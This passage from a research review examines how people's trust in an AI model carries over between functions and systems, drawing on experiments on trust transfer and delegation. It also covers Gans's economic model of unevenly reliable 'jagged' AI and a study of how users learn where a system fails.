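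The new task made very little difference to these expectations. Among people with the same previous belief, the starting expectation was 0.5 points lower for travel planning than for grammar and 2.5 points lower for picture questions, and neither difference was statistically significant. The assistant actually did 30 points better at travel planning than at grammar, and 60 points better at picture questions. People had almost no idea in advance which functions would be strong, so it isn't surprising that they relied on what they had just seen.

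Some of the 0.296 probably reflects differences in how much people trust machines in general, rather than carry-over. Someone with high general trust will finish one task with a high opinion of the system and start the next with a high expectation, even if the first task has no effect on the second. Such differences were large in this study, where each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation went with a starting expectation 8.4 points higher. The main model adjusts imperfectly for differences between people. When the researchers added further controls, they included AI literacy and enjoyment of thinking but not general trust in automation.

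Their appendix has two other estimates that deal with this problem in different ways.

| What predicts the next expectation | Coefficient | Effect of a 50-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Final belief, pooled model | 0.432 | 21.6 points |
| Final belief, main model | 0.296 | 14.8 points |
| Actual accuracy on the previous task | 0.088 | 4.4 points |
| Final belief, each person compared only with themselves | 0.041 | 2.1 points (not significant) |

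Comparing people only with themselves removes all stable differences in optimism, and most of the carry-over disappears with them. But this estimate is probably too low. It is based on how much people's expectations rose between the start of their second task and the start of their third. Because beliefs change slowly, someone who happens to start the second task with a high expectation will tend to finish it with a high opinion, and their expectation then has less room to rise by the start of the third. High opinions therefore tend to go with small rises, which lowers the estimate.

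The estimate based on actual accuracy is the most convincing evidence that experience with one task affects expectations for the next. The order of tasks was random, so optimists were no more likely than pessimists to have just done the picture questions. The effect is modest, however. Having just done a task with 90% accuracy rather than one with 30% raised people's expectations for the next task by about 5 points.

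### Slow learning within a task

A 60-point difference in accuracy can have such a small effect partly because people's beliefs followed the assistant's accuracy only slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared the changes in belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In their version, an opinion works like a tally of past answers. A person who expects 70% accuracy, and holds that view as firmly as if it came from ten answers, has an imaginary tally of seven right and three wrong. Each real answer is added to the tally, and the t-th one should change the belief by

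(f − m) / (n + t).

Here f is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, m is the belief just before the answer, and n is the size of the imaginary tally. To find n, the researchers asked participants before each task what they would believe if the next answer was right and if it was wrong. The person with the tally of ten should say 73% (8 out of 11) and 64% (7 out of 11). Someone less sure of their opinion would give percentages further apart.

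Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but by only 0.52 times as much as the formula prescribes. This estimate uses the 3,430 rounds that passed the strictest check on the answers to the two hypothetical questions. A looser check, which 5,670 rounds passed, gave 0.47. People may have reacted somewhat more strongly than this suggests, because answers to hypothetical questions are rough and random error in n tends to bring the estimate closer to zero.

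The example of the person with the tally of ten shows how slow updating and carry-over fit together. Bayes' rule would lower this person's belief from 70% to 50% after ten rounds of grammar at 30% accuracy, or raise it to 80% after ten picture questions at 90%. Someone who moves about half as far ends up at roughly 60% or 75%, so a 60-point difference in accuracy produces a difference of about 15 points in belief. If 0.296 of that carries over, expectations of the next task differ by just under 5 points, close to what the researchers' estimate from actual accuracy, 0.088, implies. The starting values are invented, but they show that the two coefficients need not conflict.

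Slow updating also makes carry-over last longer. If two such people start a new task 15 points apart, they will still be about 11 points apart after ten rounds of seeing the same answers, all marked right or wrong. Feedback outside an experiment is usually less complete.

### From belief to delegation

Participants delegated more questions to the assistant when they thought better of it, and fewer when they were more confident in themselves. With both measured from 0 to 1, the log-odds of delegating rose by 1.92 per unit of belief in the assistant and fell by 1.54 per unit of self-confidence. A rise of 0.1 in belief multiplied the odds by 1.21, and the same rise in self-confidence multiplied them by 0.86. Biswas and colleagues describe beliefs about the AI as the main driver of delegation, but the two coefficients are close enough, given their margins of error, that self-confidence may matter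 almost as much.

These numbers give a rough idea of how much carry-over changes what people do. The two people whose opinions differ by 50 points after one task differ by 15 in their expectations of the next. If the more sceptical one has a 50% chance of handing over the first question, the other has a chance of about 57%, or about 60% with the pooled estimate. A 50-point difference in opinion therefore leads to a difference of about seven to ten percentage points in use.

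Even this may be too high, because the researchers estimated the two steps separately and did not vary people's beliefs directly. Someone may both trust the assistant and use it a lot for some other reason, such as disliking the task.

### Whether people ought to start afresh

Biswas and colleagues take complete resetting as the rational standard, and they count any β above zero as a departure from it. This is right only if success at one task tells you nothing about success at another. Suppose accuracy on two tasks varies among the assistants a person might come across, by about the same amount for each task, with averages μ₁ and μ₂ and a correlation of ρ. The best simple estimate for the second task is then

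μ₂ + ρ × (estimated accuracy on the first task − μ₁).

So the rational carry-over β equals the correlation ρ. A carry-over of 0.3 is right if the correlation is 0.3, too weak if the correlation is higher, and too strong if it is lower. The "general intelligence" bias that Kelly and colleagues found in their trivia experiment is a mistake about the size of ρ, which people can make even when some carry-over is justified.

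For language models, ρ is very unlikely to be zero. Larger and newer models generally beat smaller and older ones on many benchmarks at once, as one would expect if a common factor lay behind the scores. But a correlation calculated from such scores is not necessarily the one that a user needs. To see why, write accuracy on each task as

A₁ = g + e₁ and A₂ = g + e₂,

where g is the assistant's general level and the e terms are its particular strengths and weaknesses, which are unrelated to each other. The correlation between the tasks is then var(g) / (var(g) + var(e)). For someone who knows nothing about the assistant, success on the first task is evidence of a high g, and so of success on the second. For someone who already knows g well after months of use, a surprising result on the first task reveals only e₁, which has no bearing on the second. This person really should start afresh.

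ρ also depends on which models are compared. If g and e vary equally, ρ is 0.5, but it falls to 0.2 among assistants whose general levels are only half as spread out. A benchmark table that mixes very weak and very strong models will therefore overstate the carry-over that someone choosing among this year's leading assistants should expect.

The participants were new to the assistant and had been told little about it, which is when carrying trust over from one function to another makes most sense. A coefficient of about 0.3 may well have been reasonable for them, but it still misled them because the researchers had given the assistant functions that differed enormously. The experiment is good evidence of how people behave with such an assistant, but it doesn't show that they were irrational.

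Another problem is that each task had only one level of accuracy. The system was always bad at checking grammar and always good at the picture questions. People may have expected less after the grammar task because they had seen seven mistakes, or because checking grammar seems a less impressive skill than understanding a picture. The researchers say they needed each person to experience several levels of accuracy, but they could have done this and still varied which task had which level, so that some participants saw good grammar checking and others bad.

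### Several aids side by side

Automation researchers asked a similar question long before chatbots. A cockpit or control room may contain several automated aids, some less reliable than others. Operators may judge each aid by its own record, which is called component-specific trust, or hold one opinion of the whole set, which is called system-wide trust. When trust is system-wide, a failure in one aid lowers trust in the rest. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) gives the example of a car whose adaptive cruise control performs badly. The driver may lose trust in that function alone, or in the car's other automated functions as well.

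In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 people watch two gauges while steering a simulated drone. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. In *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), they reported that people who had a perfect aid next to an unreliable one tended to treat the two as a unit.

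Suppose one aid is right 100% of the time and the other 70%, and an operator judges both by their average of 85%. The operator would then underestimate the first aid and overestimate the second.

| Operator's own accuracy | Judges each aid separately | Judges both by the average |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | uses only the perfect aid: 95% overall | uses neither: 90% overall |
| 80% | uses only the perfect aid: 90% overall | uses both: 85% overall |

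With system-wide trust, both operators lose five points, the more skilled one by giving up a perfect aid and the less skilled one by relying on a poor one.

Pooling is sometimes reasonable, because the common-factor argument also applies to hardware. Two aids may share a sensor or a maintenance crew, so a fault in one is a warning about the other.

It is hard to say how far these results apply to a general assistant. Steering took up some of the participants' attention, which would make it harder to keep a separate record for each aid, and the two aids did the same kind of job. Both features favour system-wide trust. But the aids belonged to separate gauges, whereas a chatbot's functions all share one text box and often one name, which should make people more likely to pool their trust across functions. In 2022 Lopez et al. still considered it unresolved whether people who use systems with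 many components tell the components apart.

### Spread from one system to another

People may also hold a failure against systems that had nothing to do with it. In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) ran a survey experiment to test whether seeing one algorithm perform poorly puts people off unrelated algorithms. Participants did several tasks with help from an algorithm. Biswas and colleagues report in their summary of the study that the tasks included forecasting and classification, and that a poor algorithm made people less willing to use the others.

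Richardson and colleagues propose that the effect works through "human-AI collective efficacy", roughly a person's confidence in what people and AI can achieve together. On this account, a bad forecast can lower trust in the next algorithm by making working with algorithms seem less promising, even if people learn nothing specific about that algorithm.

Biswas and colleagues also describe an experiment on moral judgement in which people who saw one AI system behave harmfully extended their distrust to AI systems in general. People who saw a human behave the same way extended less of their distrust to other humans.

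If distrust spreads between unrelated algorithms, using separate narrow tools instead of a general assistant can't fully contain the damage from one tool's failure. A bad translation tool could still reduce people's trust in a good spreadsheet tool. Separation may limit the damage, though, since people have more reason to connect two functions of one product than two products from different makers. To test this, an experimenter would have to present the same failure both as another function of the same assistant and as a separate tool.

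### How many functions the interface shows

All the effects so far came from seeing a system succeed or fail. But people often read a list of a system's functions before trying any of them, and a long list might itself affect their trust. They could take it as a sign of general ability, or suspect that the system does nothing particularly well.

In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), Mao, Shi and colleagues tested this with 270 American Reddit users in July 2026. Participants installed a browser extension that placed an "AI Assistant" panel beside a Reddit post about updated COVID-19 vaccines. The panel summarised the post for everyone, and for some participants it also tagged the topic and checked the facts. A line at the top gave the number of functions, either one or three. The researchers drafted the outputs in advance with Anthropic's Claude 4.8 and checked them, so everyone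 in a group saw the same text. Half the participants also saw a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its analysis.

People noticed the difference in breadth, as showing three functions raised ratings of how multifunctional the assistant was by about 0.8 standard deviations. The effects on trust were much smaller, and none was statistically significant. Ratings of the assistant's ability and integrity each rose by about 0.2 standard deviations, and ratings of its benevolence rose by less than 0.1. Perceived intelligence rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The explanation had no reliable effect on any of the ratings.

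The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect on trust. The margin of error for perceived ability runs from slightly below zero to nearly half a standard deviation. The three-function panel also contained more text, and one of the added functions was a fact-check, which might raise trust for reasons unrelated to breadth.

In the same data, people who rated the assistant as more multifunctional also rated it as much more intelligent (a standardised coefficient of 0.60), and those who rated it as more intelligent had more trust in its ability (0.65). Researchers who ran a survey without random assignment might mistake these links for evidence that breadth greatly increases trust, when people who like an assistant may give it high marks for everything. The random comparison is much better evidence, and Mao and colleagues also distinguish what they assigned from what they only measured.

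Participants read the panel and filled in a questionnaire, but did not use the assistant to make any decisions. The results therefore measure stated trust, not whether people would have relied more on the three-function version.

### One general adviser or four specialists

Another way to change the displayed scope is to put the same answers under different names. In *Different but Equal*, Pinhanez, Candello and colleagues (2018) did this with *finch*, a Portuguese-language chat system that gave Brazilians advice on low-risk investments. In the "specialist" version, three bots introduced themselves as experts on savings accounts, treasury bonds and bank deposit certificates, and a fourth guided the conversation. In the "generalist" version, a single investment adviser delivered the same messages. Both versions used the same underlying system, an older kind of chatbot that recognised what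 a question was about and returned an answer someone had written in advance.

Participants reported about the same trust in the single adviser as in the team. In a test with 69 people, 18 of the 33 who used the single adviser agreed that it knew enough about finance to help them decide, as did 20 of the 36 who used the team. Seventeen people in each group said they would trust the system to make a decision. The groups also made similar investment choices, and among people who received a recommendation, 82% agreed with the single adviser and 86% with the team. With so few participants, though, the test could easily have missed a true difference of 20 percentage points in trust.

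The topics people asked about did differ. In the 41 conversations the researchers analysed in detail, questions about the three products made up 47% of users' messages to the team and 36% of messages to the single adviser. Other financial topics, including investments that *finch* had no information about, made up 10% and 17% respectively. The researchers used one-sided tests, which assume the direction of the difference in advance. With ordinary two-sided tests, the difference in other topics would still be significant, but only just, and the difference in questions about the three products would not be significant.

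A laboratory follow-up with 16 people suggests a reason. One participant who used the team said he hadn't thought to ask about other investments because he saw three experts and assumed the system covered three products. Here the labels helped people understand the system's limits. They would be less helpful on a broad model that could also answer the other questions, since people might never ask them.

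The 16 people in the laboratory tried both versions, and most thought the two were equally knowledgeable, but 12 would have recommended the single adviser to a friend, often because it was simpler. With the team, they had to think about whom to ask and sometimes had to type an expert's name. Separate narrow tools require the same kind of effort, but more of it. Conversations in the larger test lasted only about six minutes, and someone who used the team every week might come to find it easier, or more annoying.

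Pinhanez and colleagues did not make any expert less reliable than the others, so their study doesn't show whether labels limit carry-over. A useful follow-up would test whether people who catch the bond expert in a mistake still trust the savings expert, and whether they trust the savings advice more than people who heard the same mistake from a single adviser. The Dutch and German team's method of scripting different accuracies would work well with *finch*'s two displays.

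### Expectations from familiar products

How an assistant is packaged can also determine which earlier experiences people carry over to it. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people from a London university use Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, in a sidebar of the Edge web browser. Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time. The participants, who had used other chatbots or voice assistants but not Copilot, looked up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and planned a day out.

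Users most often thought of Copilot as a search engine that summarised its results. They assumed that it favoured popular pages, and some suspected that companies could pay to appear in its answers, as they can on Google. They also brought ideas from other chatbots about how to phrase requests, but these often conflicted. Some wrote long requests because they thought detail produced better answers, while others kept them short so that the system wouldn't miss anything.

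Seymour and colleagues point out that the comparison with a search engine was fairly accurate, since Copilot bases its answers on searches with Bing, Microsoft's search engine. But participants' experience with academic papers, where a reference normally supports the claim beside it, could still mislead them. Many took the presence of a link as enough evidence for a claim. One asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and judged a cited health-service page trustworthy from its address. When the interviewer asked what the page was about, it turned out to describe a training course called "Sage and Thyme", on how to talk to people in distress.

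The interviews can't show how common such mistakes are, and most participants were young women. But the interviews do suggest that putting the same model into a browser, a word processor or a phone may change how people check its answers as well as how much they trust it. Several participants said they would verify important answers with a web search, which could easily lead them back to the pages Copilot had used.

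## An economic model of a system that is reliable only in places

The experiments on inference and carry-over show how people misjudge an uneven system, but not how much they would gain by judging it correctly. The economist Joshua Gans (2026) tries to quantify that gain in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. AI is often called "jagged" when it does one task well and fails at another that looks much the same, as happened in an experiment with management consultants that Gans cites. His model uses no data, and its numbers don't describe any real product. It is useful because it separates how good a system is from how well its users know where it is good.

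### A bridge with uneven spans

Gans starts with a bridge. The pylons are tasks on which the system knows the right answer, and the planks between them are tasks on which it has to guess from the nearest things it knows. Long spans sag more than short ones. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages them gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the way on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the span under their feet averages

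0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

This is the inspection paradox. It also affects bus passengers, because more of them arrive during a long gap between buses than during a short one. If the walker needs an average below 6 metres to be safe, the engineer will approve a bridge that is unsafe for the walker.

The two averages also respond differently to repairs. A new pylon in the middle of the 8-metre span leaves spans of 2, 4 and 4 metres, and the walker's average falls to 3.6 metres. A new pylon in the middle of the 2-metre span leaves spans of 1, 1 and 8 metres, and the walker's average falls only slightly, to 6.6 metres. The engineer's average is 3.3 metres either way. Gans proves that the best place for one more pylon is always the middle of the longest span.

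### The threshold for using the system blind

In the full model, tasks are points on a line, with similar tasks close together, and the right answer to each task is a number. The answers to two tasks a distance d apart differ by a random amount with mean zero and variance d, so answers tend to differ more as tasks become less alike. Mathematicians call this kind of random variation Brownian motion. Gans adapted this set-up from *A Quest for Knowledge* (2021), in which Carnehl and Schneider use it to model how knowing the answer to one question helps with others.

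The system knows the answers at points that lie at random along the line, with an average of λ points per unit of length. Everywhere else it draws a straight line between the two nearest known answers. At a distance a from one known point and b from the other, its expected squared error is

ab / (a + b).

This quantity, called "error" for short, is zero at a known point and highest halfway between two adjacent known points. In a gap of length X, the error peaks at X/4 and averages X/6.

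The average gap is 1/λ long, but the average task lies in a longer one. Starting from a random task, the nearest known point to the right is on average 1/λ away, and so is the nearest one to the left, so the gap around the task averages 2/λ. The average error is therefore

(1/6) × (2/λ) = 1/(3λ).

Someone who forgot the inspection paradox and used the average gap would arrive at half this figure.

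Gans then sets the value of using the system on a task at 1 − error/q. A perfect answer is worth 1. When the error equals q, using the system is no better than doing without it, and a larger error does harm. So q is the largest error a user can tolerate. It is high when mistakes do little damage or are easy to spot, and low when they are serious.

A "blind" user knows how good the system is on average but not on the task at hand. For this user, the average value of relying on it is

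1 − 1/(3λq) = 1 − 1/R, where R = 3λq.

The index R is the tolerable error divided by the average error. A blind user should adopt the system only if R is at least 1. Suppose a system has two known points per unit of length, so its average error is 1/6. Someone thinking up names for a café might tolerate an error of 1/3, which gives an R of 2 and an average value of 0.5. Someone working out drug doses might tolerate an error of only 1/12, which gives an R of 0.5 and an average value of −1. The second user is right to refuse the system, even if both users agree completely about how good it is.

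### What it is worth to know where the system fails

Gans compares the blind user with one who can see the error on each task before deciding whether to use the system. He calls the second user "calibrated", but someone who is well calibrated in Lee and See's sense may know only the system's average reliability, so "informed" is a clearer name.

On the bridge, with a tolerance of 1, the informed user can rely on the system anywhere on a 2-metre span, but only within about 1.2 metres of a pylon on an 8-metre span. They use it for 43% of tasks and do the rest themselves. The blind user faces an average error of 1.13 (6.8 divided by 6), which is slightly above the tolerance, so they do every task themselves.

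With known points at random, the informed user's average value is

∫₀¹ [1 − 6a/R + (1 + 6a/R) e^(−R/(3a))] dt, where a = t(1 − t)

and t is how far across its gap a task lies, from 0 to 1. Working this out for several values of R gives the following.

| R | Blind user's value | Informed user's value | Share of tasks on which the informed user relies on the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (refuses it) | 0.18 | 35% |
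| 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 88% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 99% |

At R = 1, the system is worth 0.34 per task to the informed user and nothing to the blind user. At R = 4, knowing where the system fails is worth only about 0.002 per task, because it so rarely fails badly enough to matter. It is therefore worth paying up to a third of the value of a perfect answer to find out how reliable the system is on a task at R = 1, a twentieth at R = 2, and practically nothing at R = 4.

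Gans concludes that human review is most valuable when a system is almost good enough, which is true when people are free to refuse the system. If an employer makes them use it for everything, his formula gives a different result, because without review they must accept every bad output. At R = 0.5, forced use is worth −1, so information that lets people opt out is worth 1.18 per task, and its value rises as R falls.

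Even people with accurate beliefs may rely on the system too much. In another part of the paper, workers bear the effort of doing a task themselves, while the organisation bears the losses from errors. If avoiding that effort is worth 0.5 to them, they will hand over tasks blind whenever R is above about 0.67, although the organisation would want them to do so only once R reaches 1. Training on the system's weak spots might do little to change this.

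*The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) models AI as a co-worker that is better at some combinations of tasks than others and that workers must spend some of their own hours supervising. In this model, adopting AI is justified only if the gain exceeds what the worker could have done with that time, so a few good answers are not enough. Workers who can easily rearrange their day have more to gain.

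An informed user can also choose when to use slower, more expensive "reasoning" modes. Gans treats reasoning as a second, imperfect estimate that the system combines with its first. Suppose the tolerance is 1, the second estimate has an error of 1, and reasoning costs a tenth of what a perfect answer is worth. The informed user should then take the quick answer when its error is below 0.37, use reasoning when it is between 0.37 and 9, and not use the system when it is above 9. Without a reasoning mode, they would stop using the system at an error of 1. A blind user can only switch reasoning on for everything or for nothing. Real reasoning modes may be less reliable than the model assumes. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists research in which extra reasoning steps made models less accurate.

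Nobody sees the error on every task, but a rough signal of reliability, such as a confidence score, would put a user somewhere between the two columns of the table. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) similarly argues that companies should worry less about a system's reliability than about whether they can predict it. It proposes measuring the system's underlying capabilities and comparing them with what each task demands, so that employers can forecast its performance on untested tasks.

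### Better systems with the same relative unevenness

Gans treats scaling, which means building models with more data and computing power, as an increase in λ. If a builder doubles the number of pylons so that the spans are 1 and 4 metres long, the engineer's average falls to 2.5 metres and the walker's to 3.4, but the walker's is still 36% higher. When the known points are placed at random, the gap around a typical task is twice the average gap, however many points there are. Gans thinks this helps to explain why models keep failing in surprising ways while their benchmark scores rise.

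It explains less than it seems to. The relative unevenness stays the same, but the tolerance of a given user doesn't shrink along with the gaps. The table implies that the share of tasks with intolerable errors falls from 39% at R = 1 to 12% at R = 2 and 1% at R = 4. Anyone who kept using a rapidly improving system for the same work would see its bad failures nearly disappear. They would go on seeing them at the old rate only if they moved to more serious work as the system improved, so that q fell as fast as λ rose. (Many people probably do something like this.)

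The benefits of scaling also depend on what users know. When R rises from 0.5 to 1, the informed user gains 0.16 per task, while the blind user gains nothing because they still have no reason to adopt the system. When R rises from 1 to 2, the blind user gains 0.50 and the informed user gains only 0.22, because they were already avoiding the worst errors.

A developer can also make coverage more even without adding to it. The general formula for average error is

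(1 + CV²) / (6λ),

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. It is 1 when known points lie at random and 0 when they are equally spaced. So a perfectly even system needs only half as many known points to reach the same average error as a random one. Evenness matters more still when large errors do disproportionate harm. Gans suggests that professional products may therefore compete on evenness and mass-market ones on average ability. It seems plausible that the maker of a narrow tool would find it easier to hunt down the worst gaps, since there is less ground to search, but the model doesn't assume this.

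Real systems are less random than the model assumes, which helps users. Gans told the Irish Times that "the problems can come from anywhere", but the newspaper's *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026) also explains that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns which methods succeed, works better in maths and programming, where a computer can check the result, than in creative writing or philosophy. Known points are therefore denser in some areas than others, and anyone who knows which areas these are has some idea of where the system is reliable. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives a broader contrast from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks while scores on software tasks rose sharply.

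A test that took one question from each gap, however long the gap, would find an average error of 1/(6λ), half of what users experience. An employer who relied on it could badly misjudge a system. If the true R were 0.75, the test would give 1.5, and an expected gain of 0.33 per task would turn out to be a loss of 0.33. But nobody designs benchmarks this way on purpose, and a test whose questions matched the users' own work would not have this bias. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a retitled version of the paper, makes the claim conditional, so that losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when an organisation mostly uses the system for the tasks it handles worst. If staff mainly ask common questions, and developers trained the system mainly on common questions, it may do better at work than on the test.

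### Learning where the system works

Informed users have to get their information from somewhere, and much of it comes from trying the system out. Gans models this as drawing a map of the system's errors from a series of noisy tests. The user believes that similar tasks have similar reliability, and always tests the task they are least sure about. After t tests, the greatest uncertainty left anywhere on the map is at most

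4sγ / (t − t₀).

Here s is the noise in each test, t₀ is the number of tests needed for the greatest uncertainty to fall to the level of that noise, and γ is the most information that t tests could provide about the map. γ grows with t, and if it grows nearly as fast as t, the limit falls very slowly.

How fast γ grows depends on the number of dimensions, which are the independent ways tasks can differ, such as subject, length, language and format. For one standard type of moderately rough map (a Matérn kernel with smoothness 1), halving the limit takes about 4 times as many tests with two dimensions, 8 times as many with four and 64 times as many with ten. This is probably the most direct link between Gans's paper and capability scope, because the tasks given to a tool that summarises one company's standard contracts differ in only a few ways, while requests to a general assistant can differ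 in many.

Gans calls this result a "speed limit on mastery", but the formula is an upper bound on how much uncertainty remains. A methodical tester will learn at least this fast and could learn faster, so experiments are needed to determine whether real people find broad systems hard to learn. Most users are also much less methodical than Gans's tester, who tries the system precisely where it might be dangerous.

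### The abstention trap

Cautious users may stop learning what the system can do. Suppose they use it only where they are confident that it is safe, see how well it does only when they use it, and learn from each task only about tasks within a certain distance. If a new version is better at a task they gave up on long ago, they never try that task again and so never discover the improvement. Gans calls this the abstention trap and proves that improvements beyond the reach of a user's experience are worth nothing to that user unless and until they try tasks further out.

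A lawyer who stopped asking a chatbot for case citations after it invented one is in this position. They may use it every day to tidy up letters, but they learn little about its citations from how well it does this. Improvements are easier to discover in tasks close to the ones they already give it. If the chatbot does unexpectedly well on a letter about a simple point of law, they may try it on a harder one.

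*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) uses a similar rule in a model of someone who divides tasks between themselves and an AI whose abilities are uneven. The person learns from results on the tasks they delegate and relies on their existing belief about the AI for the rest, so that belief counts for more when they delegate less.

In practice, some people probably escape the trap. They hear about new models from coworkers and the news, and Biswas and colleagues found that experience with one function has a modest effect on what people expect of other functions.

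The proof also assumes that an update never makes the system worse at anything. This holds by definition if scaling only adds known points, but it isn't always true of language models. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with high overall scores on a grammar test still fail badly on particular constructions. Performance on some of these constructions barely improved, or even got worse, with many times more training data. In one experiment, a small model the size of GPT-2 got better at one construction and then worse again during training. This is weak evidence about today's largest models. But if updates sometimes break things, people have good reason to avoid untested functions, even though they miss out on some benefits, and they also need to recheck the functions they already trust.

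### Spreading the same knowledge over more tasks

Gans does not ask what happens when a developer makes a system broader. The answer below comes from adding one step to his model and is not a result from his paper.

Suppose a developer can afford a fixed number of known points, N, and chooses the length of line, L, over which to spread them. The density is then N/L, and

R = 3Nq/L.

Doubling the range of tasks halves R. Suppose also that the user's work lies evenly along a line longer than any version of the system covers, and that they gain nothing on tasks outside its range. Their total gain is the range multiplied by the average value per task. Since L = 3Nq/R, the total is

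3Nq × (average value per task) / R.

The factor 3Nq is the same for every version of the system, so the table leaves it out, and the range is simply 1/R.

| R | Range | Blind user, per task | Blind user, total | Informed user, per task | Informed user, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

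Doubling the range from 0.25 to 0.5 helps both users. The system becomes less reliable on each task, but it covers twice as many tasks and is still good enough on most of them. Doubling the range again eliminates the blind user's gain, while the informed user's total rises by another 0.06. The best range for the blind user is where R is exactly 2, so they should want the developer to stop widening the range well before they would give up the system.

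Even the informed user gains little from breadth beyond this. Their total peaks at about 0.36, when the range is nearly three times as wide as in the last row, and then falls back towards 0.33. By then the known points are so far apart that the system is competent only close to each one, and each point is worth the same wherever it lies. The informed user can tolerate a system that is far too broad because they ignore most of it, but the blind user can't.

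These totals are for someone whose work is as varied as the system. The columns for value per task apply to a specialist whose tasks all lie within the narrowest range. For them, widening the system from 0.25 to 1 cuts the value of each task from 0.75 to 0 if they are blind and to 0.34 if they are informed. When the stock of knowledge is fixed, they lose from breadth however well they know the system.

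### When a broader system also knows more

All of this assumes that a broader system gains no extra knowledge. That may be roughly right for a small team with a fixed budget for expert-written examples, but it is a poor description of frontier models, the most capable general systems of their time. Their developers have added data and computing power along with new tasks, and what a model learns in one area may help in another.

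Suppose doubling the range multiplies the number of known points by g. The blind user with varied work then gains from the change if

g > 4 / (R + 1),

where R is the value before the change and is at least 1. Starting from R = 1, knowledge has to more than double. Starting from R = 2, it has to grow by more than a third, and above R = 3 the blind user gains even if it doesn't grow at all. The specialist is harder to please. They gain only if g is above 2, so that known points become denser on their own ground.

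Say a narrow tool has an R of 4 and a general assistant has four times its range. If the assistant has eight times as much knowledge as the tool, its R is 8, and it is worth 0.875 per task to a blind user on the tool's own job, compared with 0.75 for the tool. If the assistant has only twice as much knowledge, its R is 2 and it is worth only 0.50 per task, so a specialist is better off keeping the tool. Someone with varied work is still better off switching, because the assistant gives them a total of 0.50, compared with 0.19 from the tool.

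Frontier models look more like the assistant with plenty of extra knowledge. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) used results from about 7,000 versions of models released between 2022 and 2026 to estimate the scores that well-made models reach on six benchmarks with a given amount of training computation. On four of the benchmarks, estimates from earlier models still fitted later ones closely, while in mathematical reasoning the attainable score kept rising over time. The study used curves that cannot fall as computation increases, so it can't show that every ability improves. It also doesn't separate the effect of more computation from the effect of more breadth.

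Makers of narrow tools can also use a frontier model by putting it behind an interface that offers a single task. This doesn't move the model's known points closer together, so if its coverage is even and R is above 1, the restriction only takes useful tasks away. It can help a great deal if some areas are much weaker than others. Suppose half of a person's tasks fall in an area where R is 4 and half in one where it is 0.5. Using the system for everything is worth −0.125 per task on average, so a blind user who knows only this average will reject it. If the interface offers only the strong area, the same user gains 0.75 on half their tasks, or 0.375 overall. A perfectly informed user of the unrestricted system would gain about 0.47. In this example, dividing the tasks into just two groups gives the blind user 80% of the gain from a perfect map, provided the developer knows which area is weak.

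## Learning, or being told, where a system fails

In Gans's model, a user who knows where a system is reliable gains from it even when users who don't know this would do better to refuse it. Nobody starts out knowing this about a real system. People can learn it by watching the system succeed and fail, or they can be told by the developer, a trainer or the system itself. There is less to find out about a narrow tool.

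### Learning from mistakes

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had people play an assembly-line game to study how they learn where a system fails. Objects of different shapes, colours and sizes go past, and an AI called Marvin labels each one as defective or not. The player can accept the label or press a "compute" button, which always gives the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting a correct label earns 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one costs 16. Defects are assigned at random, so players can't learn to spot them. They can only learn which objects Marvin gets wrong, such as small circles.

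These payoffs make earnings a good measure of that knowledge. If Marvin is right 80% of the time, accepting everything earns on average

0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object,

the same as computing everything. Someone who knows exactly where Marvin fails earns 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents.

Twenty-five online workers played each version of the game. On average, players got better with practice, but not smoothly. One player, whose Marvin failed on small circles, first learned to reject its labels for small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. After learning about those, the player accepted another wrong label for a small red circle. The player needed about 45 objects to work out that colour didn't matter.

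Players earned less when Marvin failed on two combinations of features, such as red squares and small circles, than when it failed on only one. They also found a pattern harder to learn when it was partly random. When Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and on no others, the share of players who made the right choice still rose over time. But that share stayed close to 50% when Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that didn't.

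The players may not have learned the pattern at all, but they also had less to gain from using it. Outside the pattern, accepting a label now earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent instead of 4, with a 15% chance of losing 16 cents. A cautious player who had noticed the pattern might still have pressed "compute" every time.

The players probably learned better than typical users would. Bansal and colleagues dropped the worst-performing quarter to remove people who weren't really trying, but this must also have removed some slow learners who were. Players also found out at once whether they had chosen well, whereas a lawyer may not discover a mistake in a contract for years.

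### Why more features make failures harder to learn

Players generally did worse when the objects had more visible features. To see why, suppose Marvin fails on some combination of two features, and a player has just seen it fail on a small red circle. If size, colour and shape are the only features, three pairs could explain the failure: small and red, small and circular, or red and circular. With ten features, there would be 45 pairs.

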